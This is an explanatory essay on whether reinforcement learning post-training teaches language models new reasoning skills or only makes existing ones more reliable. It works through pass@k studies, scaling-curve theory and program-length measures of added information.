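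*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Even evidence as strong as 148 to 1 can't overcome prior odds of a million to one against. The mathematics is much older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to statistical physics and control theory. The formula also applies to preference tuning with a reward model, because RLHF and RLVR differ here only in where the reward comes from (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

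But the formula describes the best possible result for a given penalty, and training may not find it. Developers can also drop the penalty, as the Olmo 3 team did. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula moves all the probability to correct responses, however rare they were, so training is limited by the number of attempts instead of the penalty. In their main runs, Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, each with 16 attempts at 512 problems, which averages about 34 attempts for each of their 48,000 mathematics problems. In 34 attempts, a solution with a 1% chance per attempt has a 29% chance of turning up at least once, and a one-in-a-million solution has a 0.003% chance. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that when training uses a fixed set of the base model's attempts, even a perfect optimiser can't recover solutions missing from that set,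 so extra passes over it don't help.

Li and Liu write SFT in the same form, which shows how it differs from RLVR. If a behaviour makes up 60% of the training examples, SFT trains the model towards producing it 60% of the time, whether the base model produced it once in a hundred attempts or once in a million. The examples supply the behaviour, so the model doesn't have to produce it first. Li and Liu rightly credit this to the source of the examples, since SFT on the model's own attempts has no such advantage. Developers usually do SFT on solutions from people or other models, though, and RLVR on the model's own attempts, so it wouldn't be surprising if SFT taught new skills more often.

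### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

The formula treats each problem separately, but training on one problem also changes how a model answers others. Cheng and colleagues built a theory that allows for this. In their account, the model first picks a strategy $z$ for problem $x$ and then carries it out to produce an answer $y$:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

One of their coding problems is to add up the differences between all pairs of numbers in a list of up to 100,000. A program that compares every pair makes up to about 5 billion comparisons and runs out of time, while one that sorts the list first can finish. A model can fail by using the slow strategy or by making a mistake in the code for the fast one.

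When reinforcement learning makes a strategy more likely on one problem, it also makes it more likely on problems that the model represents in a similar way, so training on many similar problems can make a rare strategy common. Suppose the one-in-a-million behaviour is a strategy that works on thirty training problems where other strategies fail, and that the model carries it out almost perfectly on them. Suppose also that $1/\beta = 5$ and that each training problem has an overlap of 0.1 with a new problem. (These figures are invented.) The overlaps add up to 3, so according to the theory's equations, training multiplies the strategy's odds on the new problem by $e^{5 \times 3}$, or about 3.3 million. Its probability rises to about 77%, compared with 0.015% after training on the new problem alone. If the training problems instead reward a strategy that fails on the new problem, the right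 strategy becomes rarer.

So reweighting can make a strategy common on a problem where the model would practically never have used it. Whether that counts as teaching a new behaviour depends on whether the behaviour is defined as using the strategy on this particular problem or using it at all, since the model may already have been able to use it on the other thirty.

### From strategies to scaling curves

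The same theory can produce the scaling curves that Khatri and colleagues and others have fitted to reinforcement learning runs. In the simplest case, there is one training problem, the model already carries out each strategy as well as it ever will, and only its choice of strategy changes. Let $u$ be the share of attempts that use a working strategy and $s = \log\frac{u}{1-u}$ its log-odds. Reinforcement learning changes $s$ in proportion to how much a small change in $s$ would improve the expected reward, which is proportional to $u(1-u)$. A change in $s$ in turn changes $u$ by a further factor of $u(1-u)$. So if the penalty is small, $u$ grows with compute $C$ as

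$$\frac{du}{dC} = k\,[u(1-u)]^2$$

for some constant $k$. Progress is slow when nearly every attempt fails, because there are few successes to reinforce. It is slow again when nearly every attempt succeeds, because there is little left to correct. Integrating from a starting share $u_0$ gives

$$kC = H(u) - H(u_0), \qquad H(u) = 2\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \frac{2u-1}{u(1-u)}$$

With $k = 1$ and a starting share of 10%, the model needs 13 units of compute to reach 50%, 27 to reach 90% and 121 to reach 99%. A lower starting share mainly increases the compute needed. Reaching 50% takes 108 units from a starting share of 1% and about 10,000 from 0.01%.

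Plotted against the logarithm of compute, $u$ follows an S-shaped curve. Over a limited range, its log-odds are close to a straight line in $\log C$, which is the log-sigmoid law that Khatri and colleagues fitted. Over a range short enough that the bends hardly show, the score itself is close to a straight line:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}}\log\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

This is the log-linear law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. $B_{\text{lin}}$ determines how many, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the line passes through $R_0$. Cheng and colleagues prove that both laws also hold approximately for the average score on a benchmark, provided that training helps on every problem in it. The error shrinks with the square of the range of $u$ that the fit covers. They state in the main text that the error bounds are below 1% for ranges of up to 30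 percentage points, but in an appendix they give an example with a 30-point range where the bounds are about 4.9% for the log-sigmoid law and 1.75% for the log-linear law.

This analysis derives the growing advantage of correct answers from the training dynamics, instead of assuming that it grows with compute. But it relies on strong simplifications. The proofs cover a single training problem, and they treat all working strategies as equally likely and all failing ones as equally likely.

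### Why the shape of the curve can't decide

The model in this theory chooses from a fixed list of strategies, so its score can rise smoothly for a long time without any new ability. The equation for $u$ needs a starting share above zero, but does not depend on where that share came from. If a developer taught a model a new strategy by fine-tuning it on a teacher's solutions, and the model then used that strategy 1% of the time, reinforcement learning could raise the strategy's share along exactly the same curve. The theory also cannot show that real training adds no strategies, because it fixes the list in advance.

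A fitted curve doesn't reliably show where progress will end. Cheng and colleagues fitted a log-linear law and a log-sigmoid law to two of their runs, and the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. When they continued training to almost twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the run that included coding problems began to level off, as the log-sigmoid law predicts. For the mathematics-only run, the fitted ceiling on MATH500 was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed.

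Learning more from a run requires knowing the base model's success rate on each problem. According to the equation, a problem that starts at 0.01% should take about 90 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. If it gets there much sooner, the model must have gained something from other problems or learned something new. An average score can't show this because it mixes problems with very different starting rates.

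### Reachable with what budget?

The difficulty with Li and Liu's view is that someone has to choose the budget. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training makes it solve the problem every time. A researcher who gave the base model 64 attempts would have a 6% chance of seeing a success, and would probably conclude that training taught the skill. One who gave it 10,000 attempts would almost certainly see a success and conclude that training elicited the skill. Li and Liu accept that reachability depends on the base model, the sampling method and the compute budget, and ask anyone who claims that training created a capability to specify how it did so.

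The method of sampling matters as well as the number of attempts. In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using 24 sampling methods on MATH500. When both models used the same method, the base model never matched the trained one with one, two or four attempts, but with 16 attempts it did so under 13 of the methods. The researchers then compared the trained model using its default method with the base model using any of the methods tested, including tree search and resampling. For every number of attempts, the trained model's score fell within the base model's range of scores. They conclude that much of the gain from this training recipe was in sampling efficiency. They acknowledge that picking the best of many methods after seeing the results favours the base model, and they found that very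 low scores on AIME limited the comparison there.

The definition is also ambiguous about search. Li and Liu include search in the budget that determines what a base model can reach, but they also list it among the ways to extend that reach. In the example of the four-part program, a base model with a test for each part needs about 400 attempts. One could reasonably say either that the complete program was already within the model's accessible support or that the search put it there. Anyone who claims that post-training taught a skill therefore has to state which kinds of search the base model was allowed.

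*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) defines reachability by training instead of sampling. A score is reachable if some permitted training procedure can attain it from the base model within a fixed training budget. Under this definition, a behaviour doesn't count as absent merely because the model needs a little training to show it. The definition also specifies what the model may learn from, because almost anything might count as reachable if the permitted procedures included SFT on a stronger model's solutions. The paper's probe is reinforcement learning with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are correct and so can't be the source of any new mathematics.

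### A test with a known missing step

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested a similar view on a task simple enough to show what each model lacked. The task has two operations on a five-digit string. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping around from 9 to 0. Applying them in that order turns 52814 into 28145 and then 58145. Each problem required two to four steps and used both operations, and a program checked every step.

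Qu trained three small models on both operations separately, but never on a mixture. The models carried out single operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts per problem. After identical reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average pass@1 of 47.6% over three runs. Gemma's rare successes before reinforcement learning explain the difference. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts per problem, which could be as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts.

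Being able to perform every step was therefore not enough, because reinforcement learning needed at least an occasional complete solution. SFT on only 100 examples of mixed problems was enough to give all three models some successes, and reinforcement learning then raised Qwen3-1.7B from 6.4% to 45.2%. When Qu trained the models on only the first operation, the same 100 examples had no effect, and the models stayed at zero after reinforcement learning.

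The Gemma result also shows that the choice of budget can determine the answer in advance. Reinforcement learning taught the model to combine the operations if the budget is 64 attempts at each test problem, but elicited an ability it already had if the budget is the 128,000 attempts on training problems. Qu suggests basing the threshold on the number of attempts made in training. But ordinary RLVR can reward only solutions that turn up in those attempts, so by that standard it could hardly ever teach a model to solve the problems it trains on.

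*SAGE* (2026) goes further, presenting a theorem that standard RLVR can't make a correct solution noticeably likely if it was too rare to show up in the base model's attempts. It proposes guided exploration as a remedy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, holds that the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training, because long training can move on from common solutions to rare ones. Each update also changes which attempts the model makes next, so a solution that was out of reach at first may come within reach later in training. Gemma also went from solving none of the held-out problems to solving nearly half, even though it made no attempts on them during training.

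Li and Liu agree that reinforcement learning can be part of how a model learns new skills, but they attribute those skills to the search, tools or interaction that accompany it. A critic could reply that reinforcement learning is itself a kind of search, since it generates attempts, keeps what works and builds on it.

### When reliability is a skill

Another objection is that a big enough improvement in reliability should count as a new skill. We wouldn't normally say that a student who solves one equation in a hundred can solve equations. If lessons raised that to sixty in a hundred, we would say the student had learned how, even if every correct method had appeared in the earlier attempts.

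The objection is stronger for long tasks, where small gains on each step multiply. If training raises a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99%, its success rate on a task with 100 independent steps rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 37%. The model could already do each step before training, so the improvement on individual steps is elicitation. But completing the whole task would have taken more attempts than almost any practical budget allows, so by Li and Liu's own definition the model has gained a capability.

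Li and Liu can accept both descriptions, as long as each names the task and the budget. They claim only that a higher score isn't enough to show that training created a skill, which doesn't make elicitation unimportant. The distinction also matters in practice, whichever improvements we call skills. If the base model already succeeds occasionally, a developer can expect a checker and more reinforcement learning to help. If it never succeeds, the developer probably needs worked examples, a better search method or new information first.

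## Can trained models solve problems the base model cannot, however often it tries?

If post-training teaches a model new skills, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model never solves. Researchers test this by giving both models hundreds of attempts at each problem and comparing pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. In the best-known comparison, published in 2025, the base models did better. Later experiments found both gains and losses from post-training, depending on the task, the training data and the starting model.

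### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by RLVR with their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they mostly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1 8B. Another project had trained these with GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, without SFT first, so the whole difference between the base and trained models comes from reinforcement learning. The programming and visual models started from checkpoints that had already received some post-training.

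Both versions received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The researchers sampled 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva (a set of quantitative reasoning problems) and 1,024 on AIME 2024. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a problem are correct, they estimate pass@k for that problem as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ include a correct one. With one correct answer in 128, pass@64 is 50% and pass@128 is 100%. At the largest $k$, then, a single success counts as a solved problem.

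With one attempt, the trained models were ahead. As the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. Two other trained models, known for strong AIME results, started with a lead of up to nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 but still fell behind. The programming and visual models showed the same pattern.

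Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues then checked whether the trained model's solutions were unlikely under the base model. For two AIME problems, they measured how well the base model predicted each token of the trained model's answers. It predicted them about as well as its own more typical answers. Two problems are a small sample, but the result agrees with their other results. They concluded that RLVR, as currently practised, makes the model favour reasoning that the base model could already produce.

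A base model might reach the right answer by luck. To check, the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them with sound reasoning at least once. For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed 12 problems that the base model sometimes answered correctly without any working. Of the hardest remaining problems, the base model had a sound solution to five out of six (a seventh was set aside as ambiguous), and the trained model to four out of six. The check covers few AIME problems, but luck is unlikely to explain all of the base model's correct answers.

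### Why the curves cross

The crossing can occur on a benchmark with only two problems. Suppose the base model solves each 2% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

If a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts, and training raises that rate to 90% on one but lowers it to zero on the other, average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a chance of $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or about 99%, of solving each problem at least once. The trained model is almost certain to solve the first problem but can't solve the second, so its pass@256 is 50%. Training has made the model more accurate on a single attempt but roughly halved the share of problems it can solve in 256 attempts. The base model has the higher pass rate from 35 attempts onward.

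GRPO can easily produce this outcome. In their training runs, Yue and colleagues sampled eight attempts per problem. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all eight fail 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that problem. Training on other problems rewards other approaches, and if those fail on this one, the rare correct solution can disappear. With 32 attempts, at least one would succeed about 48% of the time. When the researchers raised the number from eight to 32, pass@k improved at large $k$, but the base model still did better.

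Less variety in the trained model's answers explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its choices were as random as the base model's. That helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at large $k$. Surprisingly, adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

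### How much coverage is lost

The controlled runs produced milder results than the comparison of released models. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
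| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, pass@1 on MATH500 had more than doubled and coverage had slightly improved. All six reinforcement learning algorithms tested beat the base model's pass@256 on MATH500. On the Omni-MATH test problems, they scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. So early training greatly raised accuracy with almost no loss of coverage.

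Pass@256 on Omni-MATH fell later in training, losing 4.4 points between steps 150 and 450 while pass@1 gained 3.2. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had gone over the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Some of the drop may therefore come from training too long on too few problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale RLVR could eventually surpass the base model.

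### What a teacher adds

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from its much stronger model R1. The distilled model did much better than the base model at every number of attempts they tested. In Li and Liu's terms, R1's solutions had enlarged the model's accessible support, whereas RLVR trains only on the model's own attempts.

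Combining the two methods can also widen coverage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make use of training problems that a model fails on every attempt. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to reach a first success. They then picked 10 problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it didn't solve in 256, wrote solutions with the help of a teacher model, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions. Next, they trained it with GRPO on problems chosen to suit its new level. They ran this cycle three times.

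Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. By the paper's count, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved in 256 attempts, and the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these. The curriculum-trained models still left 350 problems unsolved, including 38 that the starting models had solved.

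These numbers warrant some caution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported benchmark percentages imply 53 unsolved problems, but the count given is 86. Some starting scores are also oddly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, scored 0% pass@1 on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH500. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% on MATH500, although Yue and colleagues measured 34.5%. The set-up may have cut off answers or failed to recognise them. If so, some of the improvement comes from learning to answer in a form the grader accepts.

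The experiment also isn't a test of reinforcement learning alone, because the model trained on a teacher's solutions. Cai and colleagues used these solutions for only 20 problems per cycle, far fewer than in ordinary distillation. If the gains hold up, they support the earlier advice to provide worked examples when a model never succeeds by itself, and suggest that a few examples may be enough to get reinforcement learning started.

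### Reinforcement learning can move coverage either way

ProRL, the 2025 project on prolonged training that Khatri and colleagues cite, is the main source of the claim that reinforcement learning can widen coverage without a teacher if it continues for long enough. This seems to contradict the Omni-MATH runs, where more training reduced coverage.

Cheng and colleagues found both effects in the same models, even without a very long training run. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. (Gemma's developer had already post-trained it, so it isn't a base model in the sense used here.) They sampled 1,024 attempts per test problem before and after training. BoxNet, the last benchmark in the table, is a planning task in which the model has to move coloured boxes to their targets.

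| Benchmark | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

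In mathematics, coverage fell after training in five of the six comparisons, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On BoxNet, coverage rose from 34% to 51% for Qwen and from 16% to 30% for Gemma. A second Qwen model, with 5,000 coding problems added to its training set, reached 67%. Cheng and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with ProRL, since large gains in coverage tend to appear where the starting model covers few problems. On MATH500, the base model already solves almost everything in 1,024 attempts, so training can barely raise coverage but could lower it.

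The changes on AIME are too small to support either side. On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen model failed to solve two problems that the base model had solved in 1,024 attempts, one three times and the other once. On AIME 2025, it solved two that the base model had not, one 24 times and the other once. Either result could easily be chance ($p = 0.5$ for each). Any claim about coverage that rests on the 30 problems of a single AIME needs the same caution.

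Some changes on individual problems are far too large to be due to chance. One CodeContests problem, the sum of pairwise differences from the last section, requires a program to sort the list first to finish in time. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, the model never solved it, because all its programs ran out of time. The same trained model solved a problem about switching on lamps 74 times, though the base model never had. The trained model lost 22 of the 377 problems and gained 12. Its pass@1 still rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, and most of that rise must have come from problems that both models could solve.

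The clearest gain is on BoxNet. One problem requires a plan that takes a red, a blue and a green box to their targets, moving the blue box to an adjacent square first. Gemma solved it in none of 1,024 attempts before training and in 749 after. The researchers compared one plan from before training with one from after. The earlier plan delivered only the red box, and the later one delivered all three. Both were in the required format, so formatting doesn't explain the difference between them.

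Before training, Gemma failed this problem in all 1,024 independent attempts, which puts its success rate below about 0.29% with 95% confidence. After training, the rate was 73%, at least a 250-fold increase. A developer who had given the untrained model a thousand attempts would reasonably have concluded that it could not solve the problem.

Gemma may still not have learned a new way to plan. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and training raises this to once in 100. Its pass@256 rises from 0.3% to 92%, even though it could already produce the solution before training. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in their theory of strategy choice, coverage can rise or fall while the list of strategies stays the same. Gemma's training also contained only mathematics, so it can't have learned the rules of BoxNet from that training. More plausibly, it became better at keeping track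 of every requirement in a problem, which it may have rarely done before.

After training, Gemma solved more BoxNet problems but got fewer attempts right overall, which shows why coverage and reliability need separate measurements. It made 1,011 correct attempts on 14 newly solved problems, but 2,819 fewer than before on the 16 problems it could solve both before and after training.

### New strategies, or strategies too rare to see

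Coverage measures whether a model reached the answer, but not how. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared the strategies in 16 attempts by the Qwen base model and 16 by the mathematics-trained model at each of 240 problems. One language model described the strategy in each attempt, then grouped the attempts by main idea without seeing which model had written them. A second language model checked the descriptions and groups.

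The trained model used fewer strategies per problem than the base model, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24. But in 487 of its 3,840 attempts (12.7%), it used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same problem. For example, one LiveCodeBench problem is to find where one pattern occurs in a text close to another pattern. All 16 of the base model's programs compared every pair of occurrences. In 11 attempts, the trained model used binary search to find nearby occurrences instead.

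Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy was out of the base model's reach, so the 12.7% doesn't establish that training added new skills. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of never appearing in 16 attempts, and one it uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance. If a strategy never appears in 16 attempts, one can say with 95% confidence only that the base model uses it less than about 17% of the time.

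A second batch of attempts from the base model would also contain some "new" strategies. In a made-up example where the model uses one strategy 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each, an average of 8.5% of the attempts in a second batch would use a strategy missing from the first 16. Reinforcement learning could explain only the difference between 12.7% and the base model's own figure, and even that difference would include strategies that training had merely made more common.

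The change in the binary search example, from none of 16 to 11 of 16, is very unlikely to be chance. But the base model already knew binary search, since it used the method in half of its attempts at another LiveCodeBench problem, described in the last section. Training seems to have added a tendency to use it here as well.

### Problems that training fixed

Another test of this question starts with problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 such problems in GSM8K for the small base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They counted a problem as wrong if the model failed when it always picked its most likely next token. They then let the base model try each problem 64 times with ordinary random sampling.

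| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k on the 29 problems (%) | 23.5 | 60 | 78 | 91 | 97 | 100 |

The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so reinforcement learning made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. But these problems were easy for the base model, which solved them on almost a quarter of its attempts, and a grade-school benchmark is unlikely to reveal skills that a mathematics model lacks. The result doesn't show what happens on problems that a base model solves once in a thousand attempts.

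In the main part of the study, Du and colleagues examined the internal activations of a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained one autoencoder on activations from both the starting model and its reinforcement learning checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthened features that respond to layout, such as paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the marks around a formula. About 86% of that strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

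Layout mattered because the reward required the answer to be inside a particular marker. When Du and colleagues amplified these features in the untrained model, its score under the strict grader, which requires the marker, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Under the lenient grader, which ignores the marker, the score rose only from 27.5% to 33.3% with the amplified features and to 30.8% after training. Most of the apparent gain from this short training run therefore came from putting answers in the required format.

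Longer training gave a different result. When the researchers trained for another 2,000 steps without letting the learning rate decay, accuracy under the lenient grader rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They interpret this as a modest gain in reasoning. The gain can't come from the answer marker, but it was measured on single attempts, so it might still reflect greater reliability. The confidence intervals on their comparable scores are about 16 points wide. It would help to know whether the problems behind this later gain were also ones the model could solve in 64 attempts.

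Putting worked examples in the base model's prompt raised its GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, worked examples raised its score from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the trained model's 61.4%. This suggests that a good prompt can provide nearly all of the gain from training on easy problems, but only about a third of it on harder ones. Since Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, better prompts might also have helped those models at small $k$.

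### What pass@k measures

Guessing becomes a serious problem when a model gets many attempts. Random guessing on an AIME problem has about a 64% chance ($1 - 0.999^{1024}$) of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries, which makes the Qwen base model's pass@1024 of 90% on AIME 2024 less impressive. The models don't guess at random, but a model whose wrong answers vary more is more likely to hit the right one by accident, and base models usually give more varied answers than trained models.

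Multiple-choice tests are a worse measure because a model can guess the right option. On GPQA, whose questions have four options, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%. Cheng and colleagues report 91% for the Qwen base model and 84% for the mathematics-trained one. Both scores are below chance, so the base model's lead could just mean that it spreads its answers over more options.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that an attempt should count only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Cheng and colleagues cite this work as showing that the stricter score can change which model appears to solve more problems. In Cheng and colleagues' own AIME 2024 data, the base model solved 27 problems and the mathematics-trained Qwen solved 25, but that lead depended on only four correct attempts across two problems. If those four attempts contained bad reasoning, the lead would disappear.

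Guessing can't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. They checked some hard problems by hand and found sound reasoning from both models in most of them. Coverage also fell in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. The base models' advantage at large $k$ is probably real in many cases, but smaller than it appears from the mathematics scores.

Even without lucky guesses, pass@k counts skills a model may be unable to use. In the two-problem example, the base model solves both problems in 256 attempts, but someone still has to find the few correct answers among hundreds of wrong ones. A programmer with good tests can do that, but a student with no answer key to a homework problem can't, and would be much better off with the trained model. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can solve, not to judge how useful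 it is.

Pass@k is therefore better evidence that a base model can solve a problem than that it can't. If the base model solves a problem with sound reasoning even once in 1,024 attempts, it could already solve it, and training that makes the solution common is elicitation at that budget. If it fails every time, it may lack the skill, or it may succeed once in 2,000 attempts. A higher pass@256 score for the base model doesn't show that training is superficial either, because the trained model may have learned to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others.

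### A test that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use problems on which a correct answer is good evidence of a correct solution, such as programming tasks with thorough tests or planning tasks where a simulator can run the plan. The reinforcement learning data should not include these problems, because RLVR can only reward solutions that the model already finds on its training problems. The training should not use a teacher's solutions either. The base model should get a good prompt with worked examples, so that it doesn't fail just because of the format.

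The researchers would first look for problems that several independently trained models solve often and the base model doesn't solve in 1,024 attempts. These would be cases like Gemma's three-box problem, but with a true base model. They would then give the base model far more attempts at those problems. If it failed 30,000 times in a row on one of them, its success rate on that problem would be below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

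In line with Qu's suggestion, researchers could reasonably stop sampling the base model on a test problem after as many attempts as the model made during training, which was about 1.6 million in the main runs by Cheng and colleagues. Each problem would then take roughly as much sampling as the entire training run, so the experiment is feasible only for a few problems. Researchers would also need to search the base model's attempts at other problems for the strategy that the trained models use.

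If the base model found a sound solution, reinforcement learning had made a rare ability reliable. If it failed all 1.6 million attempts at a problem that the trained models usually solve, and never used their strategy on any other problem, reinforcement learning had taught them something that that many samples from the base model could not find.

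## How much information does post-training add?

Repeated attempts can show that a base model has a skill but not that it lacks one, because the next attempt might succeed. Some researchers therefore measure how much information a model needs before it performs well, since teaching a new skill should take much more information than bringing out an existing one.

The amount of information post-training adds is often tiny compared with the size of the model, in one case 26 bytes. This is good evidence that adapting a model can take very little information, but weaker evidence that the model learns no new skill, because a computer can develop a lot of ability from a short set of rules.

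### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure information as the length of a computer program. A task $T$ consists of a supply of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. In grade-school mathematics, an input is a problem like Natalia's, and the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program $P$ whose average score is at least $\delta$:

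$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta \,\}$$

A program that solves 90% of word problems unaided has to read English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. A second definition lets the program use a model's weights $\theta$ for free:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

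The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. On this reading, the SAH is the claim that for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program is enough if it can use a pre-trained model.

No one can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any working program is an upper bound on it. The researchers wrote their programs in Python and didn't count standard libraries toward the length. Some programs contained a prompt with worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. Others contained training data and fine-tuned the model on it before answering. A third group contained adapter weights, which are the trained values of a small set of added parameters, usually stored at 16 bits each.

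They used the model itself to compress the prompts and training data. A token takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits if the model gives it probability $p$. For example, if the model gives "72" a probability of one half after "48 + 24 =", that token takes one bit. If the probability were one in a thousand, it would take about ten bits. Text that the model already predicts well therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length.

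### How short the programs are

Without adaptation, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The Python script takes up most of that program, about 350 to 460 bytes depending on the method, so the compressed examples and instructions come to less than 200 bytes. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%.

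These models had finished only the first stage of pre-training, so the worked mathematics that developers add in mid-training can't explain the result. The smaller Olmo 3 7B took about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, the instruction-following test. One would expect the opposite if format took fewer bits to learn than mathematics, although both numbers are only upper bounds.

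Some of those bounds are very loose. The base checkpoint of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the program must store every weight of a fully fine-tuned model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their whole GSM8K training set at about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. A program that stored this dataset and repeated the fine-tuning should produce the same model and be less than a thousandth as long.

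The post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. The researchers take this to mean that post-training makes accessible what the model had learned in pre-training. But the definition excludes everything in the weights from the program length, including whatever post-training put there. If post-training had taught the model grade-school mathematics from scratch, the program length would have dropped sharply in the same way.

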